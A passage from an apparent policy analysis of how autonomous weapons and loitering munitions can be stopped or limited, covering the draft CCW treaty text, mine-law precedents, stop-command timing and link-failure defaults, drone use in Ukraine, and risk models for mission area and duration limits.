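Elsewhere, the directive requires interfaces with clear procedures for operators to activate and deactivate the weapon's functions. It also defines an operator-supervised weapon as one whose operators can intervene and terminate engagements "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". It does not require every autonomous weapon to be operator-supervised, but it does reward supervision. Some supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles against missiles and other objects are exempt from the review by senior officials that other autonomous weapons must normally pass before development and again before fielding.

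The Political Declaration has a different gap. Its deactivation clause applies when a system shows unintended behavior, such as a munition leaving its search area. The clause does not cover a munition that dives at the correct type of radar beside a school, because the munition is behaving as its designers intended. Article 57 still requires the attack to stop, because the situation has changed. Under the first version of the declaration, from February 2023, states should build military AI with the ability to disengage or deactivate it. The November version lists deactivation only as an example of an appropriate safeguard, so a government can endorse the text, choose another safeguard and build a weapon without a stop command.

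### "At any time", "timely" and "and/or"

Read literally, China's phrase "at any time" covers the whole period from activation to impact. A munition without a link to its operator would fail this requirement, and a munition with a link would fail it whenever the link is down. A weapon that an operator can abort during the search but not in the final dive would also fail. The requirement would therefore exclude a large share of the missiles and torpedoes that armed forces already own, if those counted as autonomous.

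China's paper makes such a strict reading hard to defend. It describes the main purpose of autonomy as reducing a weapon's dependence on people and external resources, and a link that has to work at every moment is a dependence of that kind. States are also free to decide on their own measures, so a government could take "at any time" to mean "at any time when we can reach the weapon". The paper does not require states to choose between the two readings, because a weapon that fails the test is not automatically unacceptable.

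The paper also uses "suspended" for acceptable weapons and "terminate" for unacceptable ones. A suspended attack is interrupted and may resume. Suspension is simple for a gun on a ship, which doesn't fire until the crew switches it on again. An aircraft-like munition is still in flight and has to do something, such as circle with its sensor disabled until its fuel runs out, so suspending its attack also requires a plan for ending the flight.

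The December draft uses the word "timely" without specifying the deadline. "Timely" could mean before the next engagement, before civilian harm becomes excessive, or merely before the weapon has operated longer than its users wanted. Suppose a ship's gun mistakes a helicopter for a missile and fires. A stop command that takes effect ten seconds later would be too late to save the helicopter but soon enough to protect the next aircraft, and a navy could call it timely. The American definition of supervised weapons is somewhat clearer because it ties the deadline to the amount of damage, although it allows for some damage before the intervention.

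The draft also requires only that the weapon "can be deactivated", without specifying who must be able to do it. It probably means a person, since the clause is in a list of measures for human judgment and control. But Roff and Moyes had already allowed another system or a process to carry out a timely intervention, and a state could interpret the draft as allowing the same.

"And/or" matters most. It permits three designs:

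- a weapon that someone can deactivate, with no built-in mechanism;
- a weapon that destroys, deactivates or neutralizes itself, with no stop command;
- a weapon with both.

A munition that nobody can contact after launch therefore satisfies the December clause if a timer ends its search. The timer limits how long the commander's original judgment has to remain true, but it doesn't let anyone correct that judgment. If a munition has a stop command but no timer, its crew can stop it when civilians approach the radar, but if the link fails, the munition keeps searching until it finds a target or runs out of fuel.

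The clause would require both protections if it used only "and", and many weapons that armed forces already use would fail it. Using only "or" would seem to let designers choose the cheaper protection. "And/or" allows the same choice but suggests that both would be better. A stricter compromise would make the built-in mechanism compulsory for every autonomous weapon and also require a stop command wherever civilians may be present.

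### Mines, torpedoes and the limited life

The idea that a weapon should become harmless by itself once it can no longer be recalled is more than a century old. During the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–1905, both navies laid large numbers of sea mines, and many broke loose and drifted into shipping lanes. China was neutral, but its delegate told the 1907 peace conference at The Hague that mines had killed five or six hundred Chinese civilians on fishing boats, junks and other coastal vessels.

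The conference adopted the Eighth Hague Convention. Its first article forbids unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless at most one hour after the person who laid them "ceases to control them". It also requires anchored contact mines to become harmless as soon as they break free of their moorings, and torpedoes to do so when they have missed their mark. The drafters thus accepted that control would end before the danger did, and they limited the time in between. Navies with older equipment only had to promise to convert their mines as soon as possible.

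The torpedo rule is perhaps the closest precedent for a deactivation clause for searching weapons, because it depends on an event rather than on elapsed time. In 1907 a torpedo ran in a straight line, so it was clear when it had missed. A modern homing torpedo may turn around and search again after passing its target. The rule was written for straight-running torpedoes, and it does not make clear whether a homing torpedo has "missed its mark" after the first pass or only when it stops searching.

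States wrote much more exact rules for land mines. Amended Protocol II to the CCW, adopted in 1996, requires at least 90 percent of activated anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine must also have a backup that deactivates it, typically a battery that runs down. With both mechanisms, no more than one activated mine in a thousand may still function after 120 days.

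Under the Protocol, hand-laid anti-personnel mines need not meet the same figures if the army fences and marks the minefield, has military personnel monitor it and clears it before leaving. Human supervision can thus replace a mechanism, much as in the December draft's "and/or". The standard is weaker for scattered anti-vehicle mines, which need a self-destruction or self-neutralization mechanism, with a backup, only "to the extent feasible".

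These precedents support the view that a lawful weapon need not always have a stop command, but they give less support to the December clause as drafted. The mine rules contain figures that an engineer can test and another government can hold a state to, whereas the draft does not state how soon a weapon must deactivate itself or how often the mechanism may fail. The 1907 rules allowed one hour, so a munition that searches a district for two hours beyond its crew's reach would exceed that limit by an hour. This comparison overstates the munition's danger in one respect, because a drifting mine threatens any ship that touches it, while the munition responds only to a radar. A treaty could allow more time for a weapon with a narrow target profile, but it would have to specify how much.

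The later history of land mines also counts against relying only on limiting a weapon's active life. For its first 30 days, a self-destructing mine will kill a child as readily as a soldier. The Ottawa Convention of 1997 therefore bans all anti-personnel mines, including self-destructing ones. Most states joined it, in effect concluding that a deadline was not enough for a weapon that its victims set off. The ICRC reasons similarly in calling for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, whatever mechanism ends their mission.

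### A requirement or an option

By the summer of 2026 the delegations in Geneva were arguing more about whether the listed measures were binding than about how to stop a weapon. In August the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged states to keep all four measures and their level of detail in the draft. The ICRC's delegate told the United Nations meeting that the measures were a minimum and all applied to every autonomous weapon, and stressed that they were modest. The deactivation measure used the word "can", so users would have to be able to deactivate the weapon but would not always have to do so.

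Israel wanted the introduction to the list to read "can include, where appropriate". It saw the measures as practical tools for complying with existing law, and Canada likewise did not regard them as cumulative obligations. Pakistan answered that states should not be free to choose among the measures at their convenience. If the group could not make the list mandatory, Pakistan was prepared to leave the question open, but it did not want the list made optional. Norway called the chair's wording clever because it did not make the list either mandatory or optional.

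If this compromise allows states to choose measures from the list, a state can restrict the area and duration of a mission but omit any means of deactivation, on the ground that the other limits suffice. That may be sensible for a munition over an empty desert, but over a town it would remove the only measure on the list that lets people respond to something they learn after launch. If the list were mandatory, the state would at least have to build in some way of ending the mission, though the "and/or" wording would allow that to be a timer.

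It is unclear whether the clause survived into the adopted text. On 1 September, Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement to the group, listed the ability to "deactivate or neutralize" the weapon among the points that states should retain, so the clause was still in the draft then. Two days later the chair presented a revised draft. According to the United Nations transcript of that morning, he said he had removed a paragraph on manufacturing and transferring unlawful weapons and split one of the control measures in two, but he did not mention removing the measure on deactivation. That afternoon Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, told delegates that the draft still set out specific measures for human control, but warned that states could read them as an optional menu.

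At least part of the list remained in the last hours before adoption on 4 September, when Turkey stated for the record how it understood the measure on changes to a weapon's mission. Austria complained afterwards that a few delegations had forced deletions and fundamental changes at the last minute, but it did not name the deactivation clause. The clause therefore seems likely to have survived, perhaps in the shorter form that Human Rights Watch described. The wording with "timely" and "and/or" comes from the draft of December 2025. The final report, which the UN disarmament office, UNODA (2026), lists as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, may have changed it, and whether a timer can still replace a person depends on the conjunction used there.

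## How a stop command works, and when it comes too late

A weapon can satisfy any of these clauses and still hit its target before the stop command takes effect. Someone has to notice a reason to stop and decide to act on it. That person sends the order, the weapon receives it, and the weapon must then reach a safe state, for instance by disarming its warhead or turning away. All of this takes time, and the order works only if

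*noticing + deciding + link + abort < time left before impact*

where the time left is the weapon's distance from the target divided by its speed.

The numbers in this example are illustrative and don't describe a particular weapon. A munition begins its dive 1,000 meters from the target at 100 meters per second, so it hits after 10 seconds. The operator takes 4 seconds to notice that children have walked into the picture and 3 seconds to decide to abort. The order takes half a second to arrive, and the abort maneuver takes another half second. During those 8 seconds, the munition travels 800 meters. The operator can therefore prevent the hit only if the children appear in the first two seconds of the dive, while the munition is still more than 800 meters away. If they appear later, the munition will hit even if the operator reacts as trained.

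Each further row of the table changes one of these assumptions.

| Assumption | Total time | When the reason must appear |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 8 s | More than 800 m away |
| The operator notices in 1 s | 5 s | More than 500 m away |
| The order takes 3 s to arrive | 10.5 s | Before the dive begins |
| The munition dives at 200 m/s | 8 s | Before the dive begins |

A delay of 3 seconds is realistic for cheap drones. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published in March 2025 by the Washington research institute CSIS, mentions signal delays of two to three seconds in flying first-person-view (FPV) drones. Pilots steer these drones by the picture from an onboard camera, so if the picture arrives late, they also notice late what is happening.

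Half a second is optimistic for an abort that has to steer the munition away rather than only disarm the warhead. A munition that can turn at five times the acceleration of gravity moves about 6 meters sideways in that time. To miss by 50 meters, it would need about 1.4 seconds, which would raise the required distance to 890 meters. Disarming is quicker and prevents the explosion, but the munition still comes down at 360 kilometers per hour.

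Reasons to stop can also appear long before the dive. If refugees enter the district in the first hour of a two-hour search, an 8-second chain is short enough to stop the weapon in time. But until the software selects a radar, the operator would have to watch every radar in the district, and after that the whole chain has to finish before the dive ends. The chain takes longer if she trusts the machine too much to look for errors.

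Designers can give the operator more time by having the munition report the target it has selected and circle for 30 seconds before diving. In the example, the operator would have 40 seconds instead of 10, but the enemy would also have 30 more seconds to move the radar or shoot the munition down.

### Switching off a defence gun

The operator of a ship's close-in defence gun usually cannot stop an individual engagement in time. If the gun opens fire on a missile 1,500 meters away that is approaching at 300 meters per second, the engagement ends within 5 seconds. The operator in the example above needs 7 seconds just to notice and decide, so a faster link would not help.

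If the operator switches off the automatic mode instead, they have until the gun's next engagement starts, which may be minutes away. Rounds already in the air continue, but the gun fires no further rounds.

Aborting a dive also gives up only one strike, whereas a crew that switches off its gun may be defenceless against a missile that arrives ten seconds later. An operator who is unsure whether the gun has made a mistake therefore has a strong reason to leave it on. Armed forces accepted this trade-off long ago. CNAS (2021), another Washington research institute, traces automated air defence back to the networks of the 1950s and describes how the US military later fielded weapons that performed every function of an engagement autonomously.

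### When the link fails

If the link fails, the munition never receives the stop order, even if the operator notices the children at once and decides correctly. What the munition does next depends on a default set before launch, for which there are four main options.

| Default | Cost in safety | Cost in military use |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the attack | Nobody can correct an error or respond to a change | Small, unless the target is a decoy or has gone |
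| Hold, for example by circling | An armed aircraft stays overhead until its fuel runs low | The target may escape and the enemy has time to shoot |
| Return | A live warhead flies back over friendly troops | The strike is lost, and the flight may reveal the launch site |
| Self-deactivate | Wreckage falls, and a failed mechanism leaves live explosive behind | The munition is lost, and breaking the link is enough to defeat it |

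Many ordinary missiles keep going after launch because they have no link through which to receive a stop command. *An operational perspective on the ethics of the use of autonomous weapons* gives the Javelin anti-tank missile as an example of a "fire-and-forget" weapon. A soldier has picked the tank and the missile reaches it within seconds, so continuing is less dangerous than it would be on a long flight. An expert interviewed in *Without GPS and constant communication*, an article from the Ukrainian news agency UNN, describes a drone that has to fly 200 kilometers on its own. A system error on the way could make it a threat to civilians or friendly forces, which he considers a serious limit on complete autonomy.

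Holding postpones the problem only until the fuel or battery runs low, and the weapon then needs a second default. How long that takes depends on the weapon. Bode and Watts (2023), in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, give the advertised endurance of the Harpy, an Israeli radar-seeking munition, as nine hours. The Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter, can stay up for 30 minutes.

Returning home suits a reconnaissance drone better than a munition. IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* describes a reconnaissance drone that, when it loses satellite navigation, can either go home or fly on until it regains the signal. Either response is fairly harmless if the aircraft carries only a camera. Many loitering munitions are meant to fly only one way, and the crew might not want an armed one back even if it could land.

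Self-deactivation is the safest default in theory, but armies have a strong reason to reject it. According to CSIS, drones that steer themselves through the last stretch of flight hit their targets about 70 to 80 percent of the time, compared with 10 to 20 percent for drones that need constant manual control and a stable link, so an army can often use one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. These figures come from interviews with Ukrainian officers and with manufacturers, who have an interest in good results, and a "hit" may mean landing within a reasonable radius of the intended point. Part of the improvement also comes from compensating for unskilled pilots. Even so, Ukraine would probably lose a large share of its successful strikes if every drone had to abort when its link failed.

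A weapon's default response to a lost link can change during the mission. A drone could finish the strike if someone had already chosen the target when the link failed, and otherwise keep flying without attacking. The 2012 edition of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 made this distinction for semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms. If communications failed, they were not to select and engage any target that an authorized operator had not already selected.

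Silence is harder to interpret when the operator only supervises. If the operator must approve an attack, silence means that the weapon may not attack, but under supervision it normally means that the attack can go on. A weapon that receives nothing cannot distinguish a satisfied operator from one who has lost contact. Designers can solve this by having the operator's station send a regular signal and having the weapon switch to a safer default when the signal stops. Whoever makes "continue" the default instead is in effect deciding that the attack should go ahead even if the operator would have stopped it. Small Wars Journal (2026) warns that the chain of responsibility becomes harder to reconstruct once AI selects and attacks targets by itself. A record of who set the default and which orders the weapon received would preserve part of that chain.

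### What an abort function covers

Bode and Watts catalogued 24 loitering munitions from manufacturers in ten states, using publicly available material. For most of these weapons, they found advertisements or descriptions of an "abort/wave-off" function, which lets the operator call off a strike if, for example, a non-combatant enters the area.

Bode and Watts describe the abort function as covering changes between the detection of a possible target and the authorization of the strike. An operator who aborts in that period is withholding approval before the dive has begun. This is valuable, but it does not show that anyone can stop the munition in its last ten seconds. Israel Aerospace Industries seems to promise more for its Harop, a munition with a camera and a two-way data link. In a description quoted by Bode and Watts, the company says that the Harop dives on its target, then adds that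 the operator can abort the attack if required and attack again with the same munition. The description does not give the latest moment at which an abort works.

The older Harpy can abort an attack without human involvement. If the radar it is attacking stops transmitting, the Harpy can break off and resume its search pattern. This abort has no link delay and does not depend on a person noticing anything, but it responds only to the loss of the radar signal. Civilians arriving beside the radar would not trigger it.

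Soldiers may also use a weapon without a working link to its operator, even if the manufacturer advertises an abort function. In 2018 the Turkish manufacturer STM promoted the Kargu-2 with both autonomous and manual modes. Three years later, a UN panel of experts on Libya reported that forces there had used weapons such as the Kargu-2, programmed to attack "without requiring data connectivity" to an operator. STM later insisted that an operator carries out the whole strike. The panel gave the incident only one paragraph in a report of more than 500 pages, which is weak evidence that any particular strike was autonomous. But Bode and Watts found that at least eight of the 24 munitions appear to have some target recognition software, and they suspect that many could already strike without further human intervention. If so, whether a person can stop them depends on how an army sets them up for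 a particular mission.

### Drones that finish without a link

Ukraine and Russia both use drones that fly the last stretch by themselves once a pilot has confirmed a target, even if the link has failed. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes the screen during one such attack. After the signal dropped several times, a message appeared that the drone was awaiting target confirmation. Six seconds later the drone had locked on, the message had changed from "Aim" to "Attacking", and the pilot gave no further input.

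CSIS reports that the pilot of one widely used system can still make small corrections if the link survives, for example to hit a tank where its armor is thinnest. Being able to make such corrections doesn't necessarily mean the pilot can abort the attack. The same system has a "cruise control" that keeps the drone's height, speed and direction constant through a stretch without a signal. This "continue" default applies only to the flight, because the pilot still has to find and confirm the target once the signal returns.

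Although these drones are not autonomous weapons when a person picks the target, the time condition still applies to them. In tests in September 2026, Ukraine's defence ministry required drones to lock on to a moving armored vehicle from at least 500 meters and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*. At an assumed 25 meters per second, the last 500 meters take 20 seconds. With the reaction times from the earlier example, a pilot with a working link and an abort function could stop the attack in response to anything that happened while the drone was more than 200 meters away. A slow drone therefore leaves more time for a stop command than a diving munition does, but the software exists because the link often fails during the approach.

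Ukraine's use of drones with AI features has grown quickly. In 2024 it began buying 10,000 of them, about half a percent of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) reports that AI targeting spread to short-range drones on a large scale in 2025 and to medium-range fixed-wing drones in 2026. The defence ministry claims that successful strikes with AI guidance increased tenfold between January and September 2026, but this is hard to interpret without a starting figure. *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas, 2026) reports a former Ukrainian defence minister's estimate of drones' share of battlefield strikes. The estimate covers all drones, including those that people steer all the way to the target.

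The best count for a single type is for the Hornet, a loitering munition with a range of more than 200 kilometers. Ukraine used more than 10,000 of them in three months, or more than a hundred a day, according to a defence source cited in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026). The Hornet's optical system can detect, track and engage targets autonomously, so it matters a great deal how often operators let it select the targets.

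Accounts of the Hornet drone differ. In *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*, Teslova (2026) quotes a weapons expert from the defence publisher Janes, who said that Ukraine could launch hundreds of Hornets towards a rough area and have AI direct them onto military targets they found there. In Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*, an analyst at the Institute for the Study of War likewise said that the Hornet could select its own target. But Trench Art's *Ukraine Has A Truck-Hunting A.I. Drone* (2026) reported that it appeared to communicate over a radio network while needing very little help from its operators. If it does use a radio link, a person may be able to stop some Hornets for at least part of the flight, but these accounts don't establish how often anyone does.

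The ministry says a human decides to use the technology. That would be true whether a pilot confirms each truck or an officer releases fifty Hornets over a road. Assessments of the war as a whole also conflict. In March 2025, CSIS found no full autonomy on the battlefield. In April 2026, Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* concluded much the same after more than a dozen interviews, though one developer said that both sides already had the capability and rarely used it. By August, Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) said that armies were deploying autonomous weapons in Ukraine. In November, activists told the Associated Press, in a story on WFTV, that drones had struck independently only in select instances, without a wide rollout. If that is right, people must still be choosing the targets in most Hornet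 attacks.

### The strike on Zaporizhzhia

The best-documented case of an attack that nobody could stop took place on 6 July 2026. About six small Russian drones flew into the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, heading for a petrol station 14 kilometers from the front. They carried cameras but no antennas for reaching an operator. One drone's software had probably selected the station's propane tanks, which matched a category it had been trained on. The drone missed, hit the wall of an apartment building and exploded near people sheltering there, killing three civilians.

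The account comes from a *New York Times* investigation that the Hindustan Times summarizes. Ukrainian commanders, drone specialists and forensic investigators examined the wreckage and found the targeting code on an unencrypted minicomputer. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, notes that the computer is not sold in Russia but is available through resale markets. Everyone who examined the wreckage was on Ukraine's side of the war, but the missing antennas and readable code are stronger evidence than the Libyan paragraph.

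It is less clear how much the software chose. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* says the operators had directed the aircraft to that petrol station. On this reading, the software chose only which object to strike there. This is a narrower choice than searching for trucks along a hundred kilometers of road, though nobody selected the particular tank or knew who would be standing nearby.

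A radio link would not necessarily have saved the three. According to The Insider, the drone failed to maneuver around a building close to the station. That error probably became visible only in the last second or two, too late for a human order to stop the drone. An operator with a live picture might have seen people near the station earlier and, if willing, called off the attack. But the planners could have taken the apartment building into account before launch.

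### One order, many drones

Stopping becomes harder when one person is responsible for a group of weapons. An operator who needs seven seconds to notice a problem with a drone and decide what to do can examine only one of eight drones during a ten-second dive. Stopping all eight would be quicker but would also block the lawful strikes. *Increasing Complexity* (2023), by the Dutch peace organization PAX, adds that when weapons cooperate and are more mobile, users may not always know exactly where and when an attack will take place. The operator may then not know which drone to examine.

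The newsletter Ukraine's Arms Monitor goes further and calls human intervention in a swarm impossible. It concludes that designers must prepare the whole group in advance for lost communications, navigation errors and changes on the battlefield. "Impossible" is probably too strong, since one order can reach many drones if they share a network.

A stop order may not reach every drone in a group. If each drone has a 95 percent chance of receiving the order in time, and the chances are independent, all the drones in a group of eight will receive it about 66 percent of the time, and all those in a group of 25 only about 28 percent of the time. In practice the chances are not independent, because drones in the same place tend to lose contact together. This makes it more likely that all of them receive the order, but also more likely that none do. The whole group also can't stop until the last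 drone receives the order. If the order passes from drone to drone at half a second per step, the fifth drone receives it after 2.5 seconds.

These group sizes come from Ukraine, where, according to The Decoder, software had coordinated drones in over a hundred missions, typically with three to eight drones and in tests with up to 25. The operator selects the area and authorizes the attack once the system has identified a target, and the drones divide the work among themselves. Robert Tollast of the Royal United Services Institute, quoted by Firstpost in September 2025, did not consider such operations a full-scale swarm in the strictest sense. Stopping them is still complicated, because the other drones automatically take over a drone's tasks if it drops out. Suppose an operator aborts the drone heading for a truck because a bus has pulled up alongside. If the software treated that drone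 like one that had dropped out, another would attack the same truck. A stop order therefore has to cancel the attack on that target for the whole group, as well as abort the drone.

Because the drones communicate directly with each other, one that has lost contact with the operator may still receive the stop order through a neighbor. The group also needs a common default for drones that the order still doesn't reach. "Hold" may be reasonable for a single drone, but in a larger group it could leave twenty armed drones over a town with nobody controlling them.

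### Is the stop channel a weakness?

From a purely military point of view, leaving out the stop channel can look like a sensible precaution, because an enemy could detect the weapon's transmissions or imitate the orders it accepts. The Russian drones over Zaporizhzhia neither transmitted signals nor accepted orders.

One reply is that a munition can have a stop channel without depending on it. It can obey a stop order when one arrives and otherwise continue. If the link fails, the attacker is no worse off than with a munition that never had a link. The enemy gains from breaking the link only if the munition's default is to hold, return or self-deactivate. This design keeps the weapon's military value but makes it less safe, because operators can't stop it where the link is worst.

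A munition risks detection mainly when it transmits, so one that only receives could stay hidden and still receive a stop command. The operator would have no picture from its camera and would have to learn of a reason to stop from another source, such as a surveillance drone or soldiers on the ground. Those sources would give enough warning if refugees entered the district during a two-hour search, but rarely if children appeared during the dive.

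To guard against forged orders, engineers can require a code that proves who sent the command, and they can restrict the channel to stop commands. Someone who forged a stop order could then save a target but could not send the munition against a new one. Manufacturers already put access controls on cheap drones. CSIS describes a widely used Ukrainian system whose targeting function works only if the crew enters a PIN before the mission, so that an enemy who captures the drone cannot use it. A PIN does not authenticate radio orders, but its use suggests that cost alone does not rule out such protection. Forged orders are more dangerous for groups of drones, because a single one could stop every drone at once. Using different codes for different parts of the group would limit the loss.

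A link also has military advantages, which the objection leaves out. The first Harpy flew without one, and Israel Aerospace Industries later developed a data link for it so that operators could designate targets remotely. A Harop crew that recognizes a decoy can break off and keep an expensive munition for a real target. This argument is weaker for a drone costing a few hundred dollars, because its users may prefer to lose it. The objection is therefore a serious argument against requiring every weapon to abort when its link fails, but it gives much less reason to build a weapon that can receive a stop order and has no way to obey it.

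## Limits set before launch

When nobody can communicate with a munition after launch, the commander controls it only through what she decided beforehand. She can choose what kinds of object it may attack, where and how long it may search, how many strikes it may carry out, and the surroundings it is used in. These mission limits don't need a radio link, so they still apply when the enemy jams every frequency.

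The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC studied such limits together. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, sort the ways of controlling an autonomous weapon into three kinds:

- controls on the weapon's parameters of use, which restrict its targets, area, operating time and effects, and include fail-safe mechanisms;
- controls on the environment, such as using the weapon only where there are no civilians, or keeping them out while it operates;
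- controls through human–machine interaction, which let a person supervise the weapon and intervene.

Only the first two are available for a weapon that nobody watches. Boulanin and colleagues want the user to have "reasonable certainty" about the weapon's effects in the place where she uses it. Measures taken at earlier stages cannot replace those she applies to the specific attack. For example, a manufacturer may build a two-hour limit into every munition, but somebody still has to judge whether two hours is short enough for the place and time of the attack.

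### The errors that each limit reduces

A munition can hit the wrong object for two reasons. A civilian object may match the target profile by mistake, or an object may match it correctly but no longer be a lawful target. A narrower profile reduces the first error. Software that requires a certain shape, heat pattern and speed will mistake fewer farm vehicles for armored ones than software that checks only for heat, though it will also miss more real targets. The second error remains however narrow the profile is, because an object's legal protection depends on how people are using it. Boulanin and colleagues therefore do not consider technical profiles an effective safeguard on their own. They suggest adding a no-strike list of schools, hospitals and areas where civilians are likely to be. That list depends on accurate maps and will not include recent changes, such as a barn that became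 a shelter last week.

Limiting the munition to a small area leaves fewer objects that it can confuse with a target and lets the commander examine the area more thoroughly before launch. However, this limit depends on navigation, and the munition may drift over the boundary if jamming disrupts its satellite navigation. A timer works without navigation and provides a rough backup, because an aircraft that flies at 100 kilometers per hour can travel no more than 50 kilometers in half an hour.

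The main purpose of a time limit is to keep the commander's information from going out of date. Ireland argued in the expert group's last week that an operator's assessment of a target degrades the longer the system operates "in space and time", according to the United Nations transcript. Ireland wanted the definition of autonomous weapons to reflect this, so that a weapon would not escape the rules merely because someone had determined its targets long before it struck.

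A cap on the number of engagements does not prevent the first mistake, but it limits how many times the weapon can repeat it. This matters more for software than for soldiers. A gunner who mistakes a bus for a troop carrier may have been tired, and the gunner beside him may recognize the bus, but twelve munitions with the same software will probably all make the same mistake. The commander can limit the damage by launching two of them and inspecting the results before she launches the rest.

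Choosing the weapon's surroundings can reduce both kinds of wrong hit. It can also reduce harm to people near a lawful target, which none of the other limits directly addresses, though a smaller warhead helps too. Fences, warnings and evacuation can keep civilians away from a fixed position. Over enemy territory the commander can do much less, so she has to choose a place and time when few civilians are likely to be present.

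### How area and time affect the risk

A simple model shows how these limits work together. The numbers are invented. Suppose that objects wrongly matching the profile enter the search area at a rate *r* per square kilometer per hour. In an area of *A* square kilometers over *T* hours, the expected number of wrong matches is *rAT*, and the chance of at least one is

*P = 1 − exp(−rAT)*

A munition might search a district of 10 square kilometers for one model of army truck. If two civilian vehicles enter each square kilometer every hour, and the software mistakes one in a hundred for the army truck, *r* is 0.02 wrong matches per square kilometer per hour. Over a two-hour search, the expected number of wrong matches is 0.4, and the chance of at least one is about 33 percent.

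| Mission | Expected wrong matches | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 km², 2 hours | 0.4 | 33% |
| 5 km², 2 hours | 0.2 | 18% |
| 5 km², 1 hour | 0.1 | 10% |
| 10 km², 2 hours, software mistakes 1 vehicle in 1,000 | 0.04 | 4% |

The formula assumes that vehicles arrive independently of each other and at the same rate throughout the district and the two hours. It ignores vehicles already parked there at launch. It gives the chance that a wrong match appears, not the chance that the munition strikes it, since the munition may already have found a real target or may overlook the vehicle. It also covers only mistaken identity, so it leaves out the risk to bystanders near a real target, such as children next to an army truck.

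Tighter limits make a mission less likely to find a target. If real army trucks enter at 0.1 per square kilometer per hour, the probability that at least one appears is 86 percent during the original mission but only 39 percent during the mission with half the area and half the time. The commander may then be tempted to send one munition after another on short missions until one of them hits something, which would cancel the benefit of the tighter limits. Real trucks arrive five times as often as wrong matches, so the first match is a civilian vehicle about one time in six, however she divides up the search. Short missions make each successful strike safer only if she examines the district again between launches, or if she can find a smaller area with more army trucks and less civilian traffic. A better target profile directly improves the ratio of real trucks to wrong matches.

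### Refugees on the road

Suppose that fighting drives people out of a nearby town and through the district, so that fifty civilian vehicles enter per square kilometer per hour instead of two. The software still wrongly matches only one in a hundred, but *r* rises from 0.02 to 0.5. Over two hours, the expected number of wrong matches is ten, and the chance of at least one is over 99.9 percent. Even on the mission with half the area and half the time, that chance is 92 percent.

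The other assumptions fail too. Refugees keep to the road, so cutting the area in half helps much only if the remaining half excludes the road. They also travel in groups, often in similar vehicles, so one mistake makes the next more likely.

The duration limit is the most useful protection against an unforeseen change. If the refugees arrive after an hour, a one-hour search has already ended with the 18 percent risk that the commander accepted at launch, but a two-hour search continues and its total risk rises to about 99 percent. The number of engagements determines how bad the result is. A single munition can hit at most one of the ten vehicles, while a dozen could hit nearly all of them.

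The commander's estimate can therefore be correct for the district she studied but useless for the one the munition is searching an hour later. She needs to know the usual traffic and what might change it. If artillery shelled the town that morning, she should expect a column of refugees and plan for heavier traffic.

### What the rolling text required

The December 2025 draft contained a prohibition and a list of measures on this subject. The prohibition bars using an autonomous weapon if its effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as humanitarian law requires in the circumstances. The ICRC sees this as a practical application of the existing bans on indiscriminate weapons and attacks. Because the prohibition depends on the circumstances, the truck-hunting munition could be lawful over an empty steppe and unlawful over the district with the road.

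The clause does not specify how certain the user must be. A fixed percentage would be hard to set, since humanitarian law weighs the expected civilian harm against the value of the target. The clause may also bind some countries more than others. According to the United Nations record of the final day, Turkey said that the text's mandatory wording binds each state only to the extent of its existing obligations, and noted that it is not a party to the First Additional Protocol.

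The measure on scale comes closest to the decisions a commander makes. Under the draft by the GGE on LAWS, states "should" ensure that the people responsible for a weapon can adequately anticipate and control its effects, including by limiting the types of targets, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements. The group's 2023 report had already recommended most of these limits, namely those on target types, duration and scope, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report*.

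The measure covers the right quantities but sets no values for them, so an army that lets a munition search for nine hours has still limited its duration. A single maximum for all weapons would make little sense, because nine hours over the open sea may be less dangerous than ten minutes over a market. But a treaty could require commanders to record which limits they chose and what they knew about the area, so that investigators could at least check whether anyone had considered the road.

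Another measure is for states to ensure that a weapon cannot "significantly" modify its mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". Without this limit, a munition could increase *T* in the formula by extending its search by an hour, or *A* by following a truck out of the district. Machine learning could have a less visible effect. Suppose the software concludes in flight that vehicles with tarpaulins are usually military and gives tarpaulins more weight. The area and the timer stay the same, but the profile is no longer the one the commander approved, and her estimate of *r* no longer applies. A column of refugees with tarpaulins over their belongings would then be in great danger.

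The word "significantly" leaves room for argument about how much a weapon may change. According to the United Nations transcript, the chair told delegates in September that he now used "material" throughout the revised draft because words such as "substantially" were unhelpfully ambiguous. "Material" also needs interpretation, but it suggests a usable test of whether the change would have affected the commander's judgment that the attack was lawful. A small numerical change can therefore be material. Ten more minutes might matter over a road when buses are running, though probably not over open water. Turkey understands the measure to permit autonomous functions within parameters that a human has authorized in advance.

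### Only objects that are military by nature

The ICRC wants a firmer limit on the target profile, which would restrict autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. Under the First Additional Protocol, an object can become a military objective through its nature, location, purpose or use. A bridge may become one because of its location, and a bus because soldiers are riding in it.

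The ICRC's reason is that objects that are not military by nature can lose their military status between activation and strike. A bus carrying soldiers at noon may be back on its civilian route at one o'clock, whereas a tank rarely changes status. The ICRC claims only that this risk is significantly lower for objects that are military by nature.

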